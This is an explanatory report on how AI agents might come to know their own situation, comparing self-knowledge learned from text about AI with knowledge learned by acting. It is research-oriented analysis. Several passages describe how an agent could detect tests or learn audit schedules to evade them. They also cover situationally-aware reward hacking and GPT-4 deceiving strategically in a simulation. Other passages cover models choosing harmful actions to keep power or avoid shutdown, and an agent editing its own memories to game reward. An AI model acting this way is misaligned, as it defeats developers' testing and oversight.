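# Situational awareness in agents that learn from their own lifetime experience

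## What an agent can know about its own situation

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, situational awareness is knowledge an AI system can act on about what it is, how its developers train and test it, and whether it is being trained or tested now. Systems can acquire this knowledge in very different ways. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting text, including research papers, textbooks and news stories about language models. It can explain in detail how developers train such a model, yet it remembers none of its own training, which changed billions of numbers inside it and left no record of the events. A household robot that has learned from every hour it has run, but has read nothing, may know to the centimetre how far its arm reaches and which floors make its wheels slip. It does not know that it is a robot, that a company built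 it, or that the company has a laboratory for testing robots.

The language model has text-derived self-knowledge, which it infers from writing about AI systems. The robot has experience-derived self-knowledge, which it infers from its own actions and their results. An agent that starts with little knowledge, as the robot did, and keeps learning from its own observations, actions and rewards is a lifetime learner. Such an agent might learn a good deal about itself before it has much social knowledge, meaning an understanding of other minds, institutions and culture, including who builds AI systems and why. Or it might need social knowledge before it could make much sense of its own position. The order matters to developers because they test a system before they release it, and a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test.

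### Definitions of situational awareness

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, treat situational awareness as a skill, and take the term from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. A system has the skill to the extent that it can identify which of its abstract knowledge applies to itself and the setting it runs in, and can use that knowledge when it chooses actions. A highly aware system would know, for example, which behaviour its human supervisors want, that it is a machine-learning system running on physical hardware, and what algorithms and data people probably used to train it. The skill comes in degrees, and a robot without language could in principle have some of it. Experimenters can test for it through behaviour. Ngo and colleagues speculate that a system would need at least a partial representation of itself inside its model of the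 world, but they do not require introspection or consciousness.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, set a higher bar. They write for language models and give three conditions:

- The model knows the full development process of models like itself, including training, testing and deployment, about as well as a human engineer does.
- It can recognise which stage of that process it is in now, wherever the stages differ enough to tell apart.
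- Both pieces of knowledge are self-locating.

Self-locating knowledge is knowing that a fact applies to oneself, rather than only to someone or something that fits a description. Berglund and colleagues borrow an example from analytic philosophy in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt but does not know that he is the man in the story. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know exactly how models of its type could score well on a safety test but not use that knowledge when it takes the test.

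By this standard, the household robot fails the first condition because it knows nothing about how people develop robots. But it does better than the film star on self-location. It learned how far its arm reaches by moving it, so this knowledge is already tied to its own commands, and it never had to recognise a description as being about itself. The language model has many descriptions but still has to work out which ones apply to it. The robot's advantage covers only what it has learned by acting. If it later learned to read and came across a notice that robots of its series have a weak left motor, it would face the film star's problem too.

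The definition at the start of this section allows for degrees of situational awareness, as Ngo and colleagues do, and requires self-location, as Berglund and colleagues do. It drops the requirement that an agent understand its whole development process as an engineer would, because that would rule out every agent without language before any had been examined.

### Five parts of self-knowledge

An agent may know one thing about its situation very well and another not at all, so calling it "aware" or "unaware" doesn't show which things it knows. The five-part division below is this report's own and does not appear in either definition above.

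*Body and control* is knowledge of what the agent senses and what its commands change. A software agent's body is its interface, meaning the tools it can call and the files it can alter. *Reward and its causes* covers which events bring reward (the score that guides the agent's learning) and what produces that score. The *training regime* is the conditions under which the agent learns: whether its surroundings are sometimes reset to a starting state, whether its behaviour now will change its later behaviour, and whether anyone is testing it. Recognising that a test is under way is called evaluation awareness. *Own abilities* are what the agent can and cannot do. *Kind and makers* is knowledge of what sort of thing the agent is, who made it and what for.

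| Part of self-knowledge | What reading about AI could supply | What acting and observing could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Body and control | General descriptions of hardware and interfaces; nothing about the wear in one particular arm | Which observations change with the agent's own commands, and when a part stops responding |
| Reward and its causes | How developers usually set rewards, and their reasons | Which events come before reward, including ones the developers never intended |
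| Training regime | A full account of the usual stages; no direct sign of the present one | Traces that resets, updates and tests leave in what the agent observes, if it keeps any memory across them |
| Own abilities | Published results for earlier or similar systems | The agent's own record of success and failure |
| Kind and makers | Names, methods, companies and purposes | Very little without language; people appear as things that move, speak and intervene |

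The table lists what each route could supply in principle. How much real systems learn from each is an empirical question. Even in principle, the routes have different limits. Text tends to describe systems that already exist, so a new model learns from it mostly about its predecessors. An agent's own experience is about that agent, but it covers only what the agent has encountered.

Some of the knowledge that worries safety researchers is in the middle rows, and an agent may need little understanding of people to acquire it. Ngo and colleagues describe "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a system exploits flaws in its reward only where it predicts that nobody will notice. They add in an endnote that this requires no planning or far-reaching goals, only the ability to detect that different parts of training reward different behaviour. A robot might learn that knocking things off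 a table reduces its reward in one room but not in another, and adjust its behaviour without knowing that a supervisor watches the first room through a camera.

### Learning by acting

The usual method for such agents is reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adapting its behaviour based on its interactions with its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, combines it with what it retains of the past into a *state*, and chooses an action. The environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning usually means changing the network's adjustable numbers, called *weights*,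 so that the agent collects more reward.

Most experiments divide this interaction into *episodes*. An episode is one run of a task, such as a game of chess or one attempt to stack a block, after which the experimenter or the software usually resets the environment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that resets make learning easier and more stable because the agent can try repeatedly from the same controlled start. Resets also break the links between what an agent does and what it later sees. If the agent isn't told about the reset, a stable world can look inconsistent, as when a resource it had used up reappears. An agent that remembers earlier episodes could take this as a clue about its training regime, but not if the reset also clears its memory.

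Some agents also learn a *world model*, a predictor of what they will observe next. It can be written as

p(next observation | state, action),

the probability of each possible next observation, given the present state and the action the agent takes. Ngo and colleagues use a system named PlaNet as their example. It learns one model for the next state, p(next state | state, action), and another for reward, p(reward | state). Before it acts, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and refines the better candidates. The part of a world model that represents the agent's own body, abilities or behaviour is its *self-model*. Since the action appears in the formula, a good predictor has to capture what the agent's own commands do. It need not keep that information in one place or under any label, and an agent that learns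 only a policy, without a world model, may hold it in a form that is harder still to find.

In lecture slides on the growing role of experience in AI, Sutton summarizes this view of knowledge as "to know is to predict experience". This describes a robot's knowledge of how far its arm can reach very well, but it is less obvious what the robot would have to predict to know that a company made it.

Experience often settles a question by degrees, and Bayes's rule gives the arithmetic. In its odds form, the odds on a hypothesis after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

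P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not H)).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's camera shows an arm that may be its own or another robot's. The robot starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the arm is its own, and sends its own arm random commands to move left or right. If the arm on camera is its own, the movement will match the command 95% of the time. If it is the other robot's, the movement will match half the time by chance. Each match therefore multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Ten matches in a row bring the odds to about 613 to 1.

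By the same arithmetic, experience cannot help an agent detect a test that looks exactly like ordinary use. Every observation is equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a million observations leave the odds unchanged. This is why Berglund and colleagues ask a model to distinguish stages of development only where there is an observable difference. The rule also requires that the agent be able to consider the hypothesis. A robot without the concept of a test assigns no odds to being in one, even if its evidence would suggest a test to an engineer.

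### Frozen models, stored memories and changing weights

What an agent can keep of its experience depends on where the experience goes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, offers a compact way to write this down. At each stage of learning, an update procedure U turns the old system and its new experience into the next system:

(new weights, new stored state) = U(old weights, old stored state, experience).

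The stored state is whatever the agent retains outside its weights, such as notes, records of past work and written procedures.

The simplest system to describe is a frozen model, whose weights no longer change and which has only the text in its context window to work with. If a tool fails halfway through a job, the model can note the failure and try another tool. When the job ends and the window is cleared, the model loses what it learned. Silver and Sutton have this arrangement in mind when they complain that in most language-based AI, little or no information carries over from one episode to the next.

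Developers can give the same frozen model a store of memories. For example, the agent writes down that the tool failed, and software around the model puts the note back into its context the following week. In the benchmark's formula, the weights stay the same and only the stored state changes. The store may include episodic memory, which records particular events the agent took part in. Because the agent's experience returns as text, the model has to treat the note as a report of its own past. This creates a milder form of the film star's problem, even for things the agent did itself.

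When a tool fails, the failure directly alters the policy of an agent whose weights keep changing. The agent becomes less likely to use that tool, but it may have no record of the failure. Such an agent could have an accurate sense of its own abilities and be unable to report any of it, much as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. This makes it hard for researchers to measure what the agent knows.

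Real systems mix these arrangements. *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) presents an agent that uses retrieved records when it acts, distils each finished attempt into new records, and then updates its policy by reinforcement learning on the same attempts. Meinert and colleagues count any change to an agent's internal state, including its weights or memory, as online learning if new evidence can keep influencing what the agent does. A language model with a notebook meets this definition, but it is not a lifetime learner in the sense used here, because it was first trained on a large part of what people have written.

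### How far lifetime learners have come

Silver and Sutton proposed the best-known programme for agents that learn mainly from experience. They argue that in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, agents can improve little more by learning from human writing and will have to generate their own data by acting. Such an agent would learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas present systems handle short exchanges. It would act through sensors, instruments and computer interfaces as well as conversation. Its reward would come from measured results, such as a learner's exam marks or a user's resting heart rate, whereas many language models now learn from raters' opinions of their answers. It would plan with a world model that it keeps correcting, instead of copying human patterns of reasoning.

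Silver and Sutton count an experiential agent's awareness of its environment as a safety benefit. They suggest that the agent could notice broken hardware and work around it, and that it could recognise when its behaviour causes people concern or distress and change course. They offer no experiment for either claim, and the two abilities require very different knowledge. The agent needs a model of its own body to notice a dead motor, but it needs a good deal of social knowledge to notice distress and trace it to its own conduct. Nothing in the programme guarantees that it acquires that social knowledge in time.

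Silver and Sutton allow an agent to learn from human data as well as from its own experience. Their main example of the coming shift to learning from experience, the mathematics system AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience. A robot in a family kitchen would be in much the same position. A robot with no access to anything human is a limiting case, useful for separating the two sources of self-knowledge, human data and the agent's own experience.

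Experience in the physical world also arrives slowly. *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a set of lecture slides from McGill University, estimates the number of muscle activations in a hundred-year human life, at 640 a second. The slides give the total as 20 trillion, although the factors multiply to about 2 trillion. Either total is small for how much people learn. The slides treat this efficiency as a mystery and raise the question of whether AI agents could match it.

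Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they would like to see in an agent that learns throughout its life. The agent should learn in one uninterrupted run, with no resets and no signal that one task has ended and another has begun. It should keep old skills while it acquires new ones, stay within fixed limits of memory and computation, connect actions with consequences that come much later, and revise its world model as it goes. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten properties. This is a demanding target, and the lack of a demonstration does not prove that it is out of reach. They also say that an agent might learn continually without having every property. Five of the paper's nine authors work at one firm, FractalBrain in London, and the nine call their list opinionated and their survey of earlier work selective.

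Parts of such an agent have been built in small simulated worlds. In an experiment by Anand and Precup, described by Meinert and colleagues, an agent learned during one unbroken run in a grid world while the rewards for different objects changed on a schedule it never saw. In other work, simulated hopping and crawling bodies kept learning without resets as their target speed changed, though they started with a prepared set of data and a known reward function. Over longer and more varied lives, agents run into two opposite problems. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning damages useful abilities acquired earlier. The other is *loss of plasticity*, in which an agent gradually becomes less able to learn anything new because of the learning it has already done. Either would harm a self-model. A robot that adapts to a new gripper might lose its command of the old one, and a robot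 late in a long life might fail to register that its arm has bent.

Such an agent's knowledge of itself would also never be complete. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Javed and Sutton's "Big World Hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that it will always seem to be changing. Ngo and colleagues add that continued training also changes the agent, altering its policy and the situations that policy leads to. An estimate of its abilities that was right last month therefore describes a slightly different agent. A frozen model does not have this problem because its weights stay the same.

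*Continual Learning Exam* tested agents that learn through stored memories on harder, more realistic work. It gave language-model agents with frozen weights 120 professional tasks, each made up of five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. The best system, Anthropic's model Opus 5 in the Claude Code software, completed 47.67% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, so an early failure prevents it from attempting the later ones, and a failure may reflect the difficulty of the work as much as any failure to learn. A second submission, with feedback on what was wrong with the first, raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems in the trial.

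Meinert and colleagues list ten properties, but none is about what an agent knows about itself. The closest is the world model, which should predict the consequences of possible actions and represent how uncertain those predictions are. An agent could have a good world model by this standard without anyone having checked which of its predictions are about the world and which are about itself.

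## The view that self-knowledge comes from reading about AI

On this view, language models learn about their situation quickly because people have already written about how developers train, test and release them. An agent that learned only by acting would have to notice that its circumstances change, sort the changes into kinds and guess their causes. A model that has read about AI already has the concepts of training, testing and release, and only has to learn that they apply to it.

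Having read about AI could save a model much of the effort of learning about itself. Suppose a model has read about 1,000 AI systems and is one of them. If each clue rules out half of the remaining candidates, the model needs about ten clues to identify itself, because 2^10 is 1,024. A prompt that gives the model's name identifies it in one step. The model can then immediately use everything it has read about that system, including who built it, what they want from it and how they test it. A robot without language gains nothing comparable from a single observation, because it has no list of candidates to narrow down.

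Text also covers things an agent might never encounter. A model could know how a safety test works and what its flaws are before ever taking it. Berglund and colleagues compare this to test questions leaking into training data. Here the leaked documents describe the test without giving the answers, so the model has to understand them to benefit. A robot would have to take many tests to learn as much, and it might still never find out what its developers do with the results.

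### From a description to "this is about me"

A language model learns facts about AI systems in *pretraining*, a long stage of training to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It then needs a cue that it is such a system, which may come from *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of further training on chosen examples, or from a line in the prompt such as "You are an AI assistant". The model can then infer that what it read about such systems is true of itself, and act accordingly.

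A model might not need a separate cue to make this inference. Berglund and colleagues think it plausible that a large enough model would infer in pretraining what kind of system it is and who created it, because including those facts would make its picture of the world more accurate. This argument is weak on its own, since pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text written by people. They add that situational awareness might also improve the model's predictions, but they leave the question open. Fine-tuning can directly reward accurate statements about the model, but it uses far less data and may teach few new concepts.

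Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked for the stage at which small open models begin to talk about themselves as AI. She studied Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers have published intermediate versions and training data. She tested 66 versions saved during pretraining and three later stages of OLMo 2, collected about 90,000 continuations of her prompts, and counted relevant phrases in four bodies of training text. The stock denial, a chatbot's statement that it isn't conscious, was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the fine-tuning conversations. Those conversations contain about 0.6 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text), compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. After fine-tuning on them, OLMo 2 used first-person AI language by default.

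This fits the account of a large store of facts followed by a small cue, but it also shows that the cue's effect can easily be lost. When Šekrst left out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak in a chat, most of the trained self-description disappeared. When she asked a fine-tuned model for its own diary, it described a typical human day. When she asked it to write as a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries contained AI-style material. The model could therefore write about the life of an AI but, like the film star with amnesia, it didn't treat that life as its own. Her models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters (another name for weights), and she does not extend the diary result to the much larger assistants that companies sell.

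### Seven fictitious chatbots

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description that appears only in its training data. They call this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the relevant facts are absent from the prompt. They took base models, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned them on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's calling code and Albatross answers incorrectly. The training text contained no example replies from these chatbots.

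At test time, the prompt contained a chatbot's name and a question, but not the chatbot's task. To answer as Pangolin, the model had to recall what it had read about Pangolin and reply in German. The researchers asked 100 questions per chatbot and did not let the models write out their reasoning first. In a harder version, the prompt referred to the chatbot only indirectly, for instance as the assistant made by Latent, a fictitious company. One set of documents linked Latent to Pangolin and another linked Pangolin to German, so the model had to combine the two.

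| What the model read in fine-tuning | What identified the chatbot in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the chatbots | Its name | About 2% |
| One description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times | Its name | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | Its name | 17% |
| Paraphrases, plus documents linking names to companies | Its company or another indirect label | 9% for the best model |

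Repetition had almost no effect, and the researchers attributed the small rise to 6% to noise in their scoring. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots without paraphrases did not raise accuracy above that of an untrained model. Varying the wording did raise accuracy, which supports the case for text as a route to self-knowledge, because real writing about AI states the same facts in many different ways. Accuracy also rose with model size in both families. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

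The absolute scores are low, and both families are now several generations old. The experiment also left out part of the process it was meant to illustrate, because the prompt told the model which chatbot's answer to give and the model never had to work out which of the seven it was. It may have imitated Pangolin without treating any of the descriptions as being about itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers used two versions of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, one trained on text about all the chatbots and a control trained on text about all of them except Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning to write film reviews. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more if it was in German, although the prompt was in English and did not mention German. The control model learned to write positive reviews but did not learn to write them in German, and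 its reward levelled off at about 0.94. The model trained on text about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

This is the clearest evidence in the study that learning from text can be fast. Both models could have found the reward by trial and error, but only the one with the right documents tried answering in German. Once reinforcement learning had strengthened the habit, that model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the descriptions no longer determined what it did.

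### Asking models about their own circumstances

Other researchers put questions about self-knowledge to finished models. The best-known collection is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, adapted several of its tasks and gave them to 18 models, the newest of them from August 2025. The tasks they reused cover four kinds of question:

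- *Human defaults*: whether the model answers personal questions as if it were a human, such as whether it needs three meals a day.
- *Influence*: what the model can and cannot affect, such as whether the present conversation could change how it responds in future.
- *Self-recognition*: which of two continuations of a passage the model wrote, when a person wrote the other.
- *Stages*: whether a given text is one the model would meet in pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation or deployment.

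Li and colleagues combined the human-defaults and influence questions into one test of 1,456 items, on which guessing would score 50%. The improvement over guessing that they report corresponds to an average score of about 81%. However, their prompt told each model that "you" meant the AI itself, not a human, which gave it a cue it would otherwise have had to find. They suspect that the high scores come from safety training and from some companies' standing instructions, which require a model to acknowledge that it has no human-like experience. A model could therefore score well because it has learned to deny things like eating breakfast, without having inferred anything from what it read.

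The stages task comes closest to testing whether a model knows where it is in its own development. It has 1,200 questions, and guessing would score 27.8%. In one, the model reads a request for keywords for a research paper's abstract and has to choose whether it comes from testing, pretraining, fine-tuning or deployment. Li and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 36 people, divided equally between high-school students, doctoral students and engineers. The median model did better than the humans on this task, but on none of the other 12 abilities they compared.

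That result supports the claim that models have learned a lot about how developers train and test AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell which stage they are in themselves. None of the human participants had been through pretraining, so they must have judged what sort of text belongs to each stage, and a model can do the same. Some questions ask whether the model's own answer would feed into an evaluation of its capabilities, but a model may be able to answer those from the look of the text too. A model that can sort texts this way still has part of what it would need to behave differently under test. It would also need a tendency to act on the answer, which a multiple-choice question doesn't measure.

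The overall "situational awareness" score in AwarenessBench is less useful here because Li and colleagues use the term for awareness of the environment in general, so the score also covers cause and effect, misuse of AI and planning how to stack blocks. They score self-awareness separately, and on that the median model fell well below even the weakest group of people. They suggest that one reason may be a relative lack of training data about the model itself. The comparison is rough because the researchers excluded two of the four self-awareness tasks from the human test and assumed a perfect human score on self-recognition.

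### Taking away the text about AI

If a model's self-knowledge comes from reading about AI, a model that has read little or nothing on the subject should have much less of it. Researchers have now built such models, though for other purposes.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each, varying the text about AI in their training data. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent machines, while keeping basic knowledge of the subject. The filter caught 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained two other models on ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a safe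 action and a harmful one that would help it keep power or avoid shutdown.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, questions covered by the invented documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

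The third column matters most, because the researchers wrote no documents for those questions. The stories of good behaviour still changed the answers there, but the stories of bad behaviour did not. Some of the effect survived fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI.

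So what a model reads about AI in general affects what it does when someone calls it an AI. The model could be applying the descriptions to itself, or it could be predicting how a character called "AI assistant" would behave. Tice and colleagues describe their measure in the second way. The main experiments do not test what a model would take itself to be if it were not called an AI.

A more drastic approach is to train only on old books and newspapers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for Classical Chinese. The developers want to study history, forecasting and how far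 a model can generalise beyond its training data. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of what any of these models takes itself to be.

In an online post, *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, a user asked the model the question in the title. It replied that it was an unmarried writer of Scottish and English descent, born in Virginia in 1856, who had studied at Princeton, then read law, and had spent most of his life in Massachusetts. Several of these details match Woodrow Wilson, the American president, although Wilson was married and did not spend most of his life in Massachusetts. This is very little evidence, because it is a single reply to a question that asked for a human answer. But it illustrates how a model might describe itself when its training data contains many autobiographies and nothing about language models.

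A proper test would have to deal with modern influences on the model's training. Talkie learned some facts about the Second World War because the filter for later documents missed some. Its developers also used two modern Claude models in fine-tuning, one to grade its answers and the other as a conversation partner. An earlier version of talkie wrote in the bullet-point style of an internet article after this process, and it could have picked up a chatbot's habits of self-description in the same way. TypewriterLM would be a better subject because Luo and colleagues limited its example answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". However, one of its two fine-tuned versions learned from questions written by a modern model, though human reviewers checked those questions for later knowledge.

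In a simple test, an experimenter could ask the model many times, in neutral words, what it is and how it came to know things, both with and without a conversation format. The experimenter could then supply clues that fit no human, such as that it answers a page of questions in seconds and has no memory of yesterday. Some models would then read a short description of a language model in the vocabulary of 1913, while others would read a description of an unrelated machine. Talkie's modern twin, which has the same design but was trained on web text, could answer the same questions.

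If the historical model claimed to be human until it read the description, and then connected the clues to that description, this would strongly support the text view, because the missing concept would have been the main obstacle. If it concluded from the clues alone that it was some new kind of calculating machine, reading about AI would matter less than the text view implies. If it never made the connection, the result would be harder to interpret, because these models are weak and the failure might reflect poor reasoning as much as a lack of concepts. On a standard set of easier school science questions, TypewriterLM scores 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for a modern model of only 4 billion parameters.

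### Knowledge about the wrong system

A model can learn a great deal about AI from text and still be mistaken about itself, partly because most of what it reads is general. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) cites work by Templeton and colleagues, who looked inside Claude 3 Sonnet while it answered questions about itself. They found active features (patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas) for robots, consciousness, moral agency and entrapment. These are standard themes in writing about AI, including fiction, and would suit almost any AI system equally well. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* takes this as a sign that the model fills in its self-description from what it has absorbed about AI.

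The text also mostly describes a new model's predecessors. In the example of 1,000 known systems, ten clues were enough because the right answer was on the list. A new model is usually missing from the list, so no number of clues can identify it, and the closest match may be an earlier model with different abilities and training. Newer text collections make this mistake easier because they contain conversations with existing chatbots. Šekrst notes that OLMo 2's pretraining text includes them, while Pythia's dates from before they were widely available. A model that reads many such conversations can learn to describe another assistant in the first person.

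Berglund and colleagues point out that claims about an AI system can also be mistaken or dishonest, and they tested whether a model can learn which source to trust. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets that described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included the correct description with no outlet attached. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that outlet's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. When the outlet was right 90% of the time, GPT-3 did so for all of them. So a model can correct for unreliable writing, but only if it has enough correct information to compare the sources against, and a new model may not have that information about itself. GPT-3 only had to recall the descriptions in this test, and early attempts to make a model act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

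A model's statement about itself can be true even if it doesn't depend on the fact it describes. Šekrst argues that a machine's report about its inner states is evidence of them only if the report is about that machine and depends on the state it describes. She is discussing claims about consciousness, but the same standard works for claims about training. Suppose a developer changes how it rewards a model and publishes nothing about the change. If the model keeps giving the old account, it is repeating what people wrote about models like it, and its account was correct before the change only because those documents were correct.

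Developers can fix some of this by telling the model its name, the date and what it can use in the prompt, but they can only pass on what they know. If a search tool starts returning last month's results halfway through a job, the model won't find this in any paper or prompt. It will find out only by using the tool and checking the results.

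## The view that learning by acting gives self-knowledge early

Checking a search tool by using it is one example of a general method. An agent gets evidence about itself from every action it takes, whether or not anyone has written about agents of its kind. This evidence is plentiful from the start. A kitchen robot that sends its motors ten commands a second sees the results of 36,000 commands in its first hour, but it may meet one of its engineers only once a month.

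If this difference matters, a lifetime learner would for a time know a good deal about its body, its reward and its training, but very little about society. No author appears to state this whole claim, but one can assemble it from premises that different people hold. Some are ordinary facts about prediction. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) adds an argument about memory, and *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a future kind of AI that would start from scratch and work out nearly everything for itself. Neither says that such an agent would know itself before it understood people.

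### What a good predictor has to learn about itself

Suppose the robot uses its world model to predict where everything in its camera image will be half a second from now. A cup on the far counter will stay put whatever the robot does, so the model can predict its position without knowing the robot's command. The prediction for the robot's gripper might be 20 centimetres off without the command and only one centimetre off with it. To predict both well, the model has to treat the gripper as something that moves on the robot's commands and the cup as something that doesn't. Robots that learn models of their own bodies in roughly this way already exist.

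The robot can also move things that are not part of its body, like its shadow or a pan it is holding. To tell these from its arm, it needs more varied experience, such as putting the pan down or working in the dark.

The robot also learns about its abilities through the same pressure to predict. Whether it can climb a five-centimetre step depends on its own wheels, motor and weight. It could make a rough guess from other robots' test results, but after a few attempts of its own it would be nearly certain.

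An agent that learns from reward also has to predict reward. In the design Byrnes has in mind, which he describes further in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the agent learns a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward a plan or situation will lead to. The agent uses this estimate to plan, then corrects it based on the reward it receives. To estimate well, the agent has to learn what produces the reward, including things the developers never thought about.

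Suppose the developers want a clean table and calculate the robot's reward from a ceiling camera's photograph. One day the robot puts a tray down on top of some crumbs and receives the full reward. Someone who only watched the kitchen might conclude that clean tables bring reward, since the two nearly always go together. The robot can learn more by putting the tray on a clean table, then on a dirty one, then leaving the crumbs uncovered, and finding that visible crumbs lower its reward. It would then know something true and useful about its reward without knowing that there is a camera or a developer who looks at the scores. This assumes that the agent keeps some estimate of reward. An agent that has only a policy might put trays on crumbs out of habit, and whether it represents reward at all is a separate question that needs experiments.

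### Remembering resets, corrections and tests

Knowledge of the training regime is harder to get this way, because much of the evidence comes from comparing occasions that are far apart. Suppose inspectors visit on the first Monday of each month and set out orange cones for the robot to steer around. A few days after each visit, the robot's software changes, and some of its habits change with it. On any one Monday, the cones are only unusual objects on the floor, but a robot that remembers six such Mondays can notice that it changes after the cones appear and that the next cones are due in four weeks.

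DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that situational awareness stays very limited in any model without episodic memory. An agent that doesn't know what it has done, which settings it has worked in or which tasks it has finished cannot know much about its situation. With episodic memory, it could learn about the people it deals with, the jobs it usually gets and the conditions in which it does them. It would also learn about its own abilities and limits, and he thinks that in some cases it could do so only by observing its actions and later recalling how they turned out. He warns that an agent with bad aims, or one working for a bad actor, could learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and use them to evade the audits.

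Memory would also allow an agent to understand an event long after it happened. DeChant draws on work in psychology which holds that people learn by reinterpreting remembered events when they acquire new information. The robot might store six visits with orange cones without seeing any significance in them. If it later acquired the concept of a test, perhaps from overhearing a conversation, it could review its memories of those Mondays and recognise the visits as tests. Developers who showed in June that the robot had no concept of a test would therefore know little about what it could work out about its June tests by December.

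DeChant's claim seems too strong for an agent whose weights keep changing. Such an agent can have an accurate sense of what it can do without recalling a single attempt, as a person can with riding a bicycle. He himself separates episodic memory from memory for skills and from memory for facts about oneself, such as the city where one was born, which nobody knows by remembering the event. A robot could likewise know that its left wheel slips on tiles after losing every memory of slipping. Episodic memory is more important for the inspectors' schedule, since the robot has to compare one Monday with another. Even so, a robot with a calendar among its inputs might gradually come to behave differently on first Mondays without remembering any of them.

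DeChant offers no experiment on memory and situational awareness, but he does cite one on deception. Researchers put the language model GPT-4 under pressure to commit an illegal act in a simulation, and it deceived strategically about three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. DeChant calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory. But it held notes from only a single task, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent could learn from months of remembered audits.

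### Why an agent's own history is easy to withhold

The same paper also gives an argument against this view. Public knowledge is hard to keep from an agent, because methods for deleting information from a trained model's weights are not yet reliable, and an agent with internet access can look up whatever its developers left out of its training. But nobody publishes the daily history of a particular robot. DeChant concludes that an agent's own past is the easiest kind of information to keep from it, if developers control its memory store.

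He therefore recommends that people be able to read, add and delete an agent's memories, and that the memories be stored in a format that developers can detach from the rest of the system. The agent itself should not be able to edit them. If its reward depended on a report drawn from its memory, it might find it easier to change the memory than to change its behavior. In the robot's case, the developers could delete its memories of each first Monday before the next one, and the robot would encounter the orange cones every month as if for the first time.

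This reverses the usual comparison between the two kinds of self-knowledge. Text-derived self-knowledge is general and often out of date, but a developer can hardly remove it once the model has it. Experience-derived self-knowledge is more accurate, but a developer with good deletion tools could quickly remove much of it.

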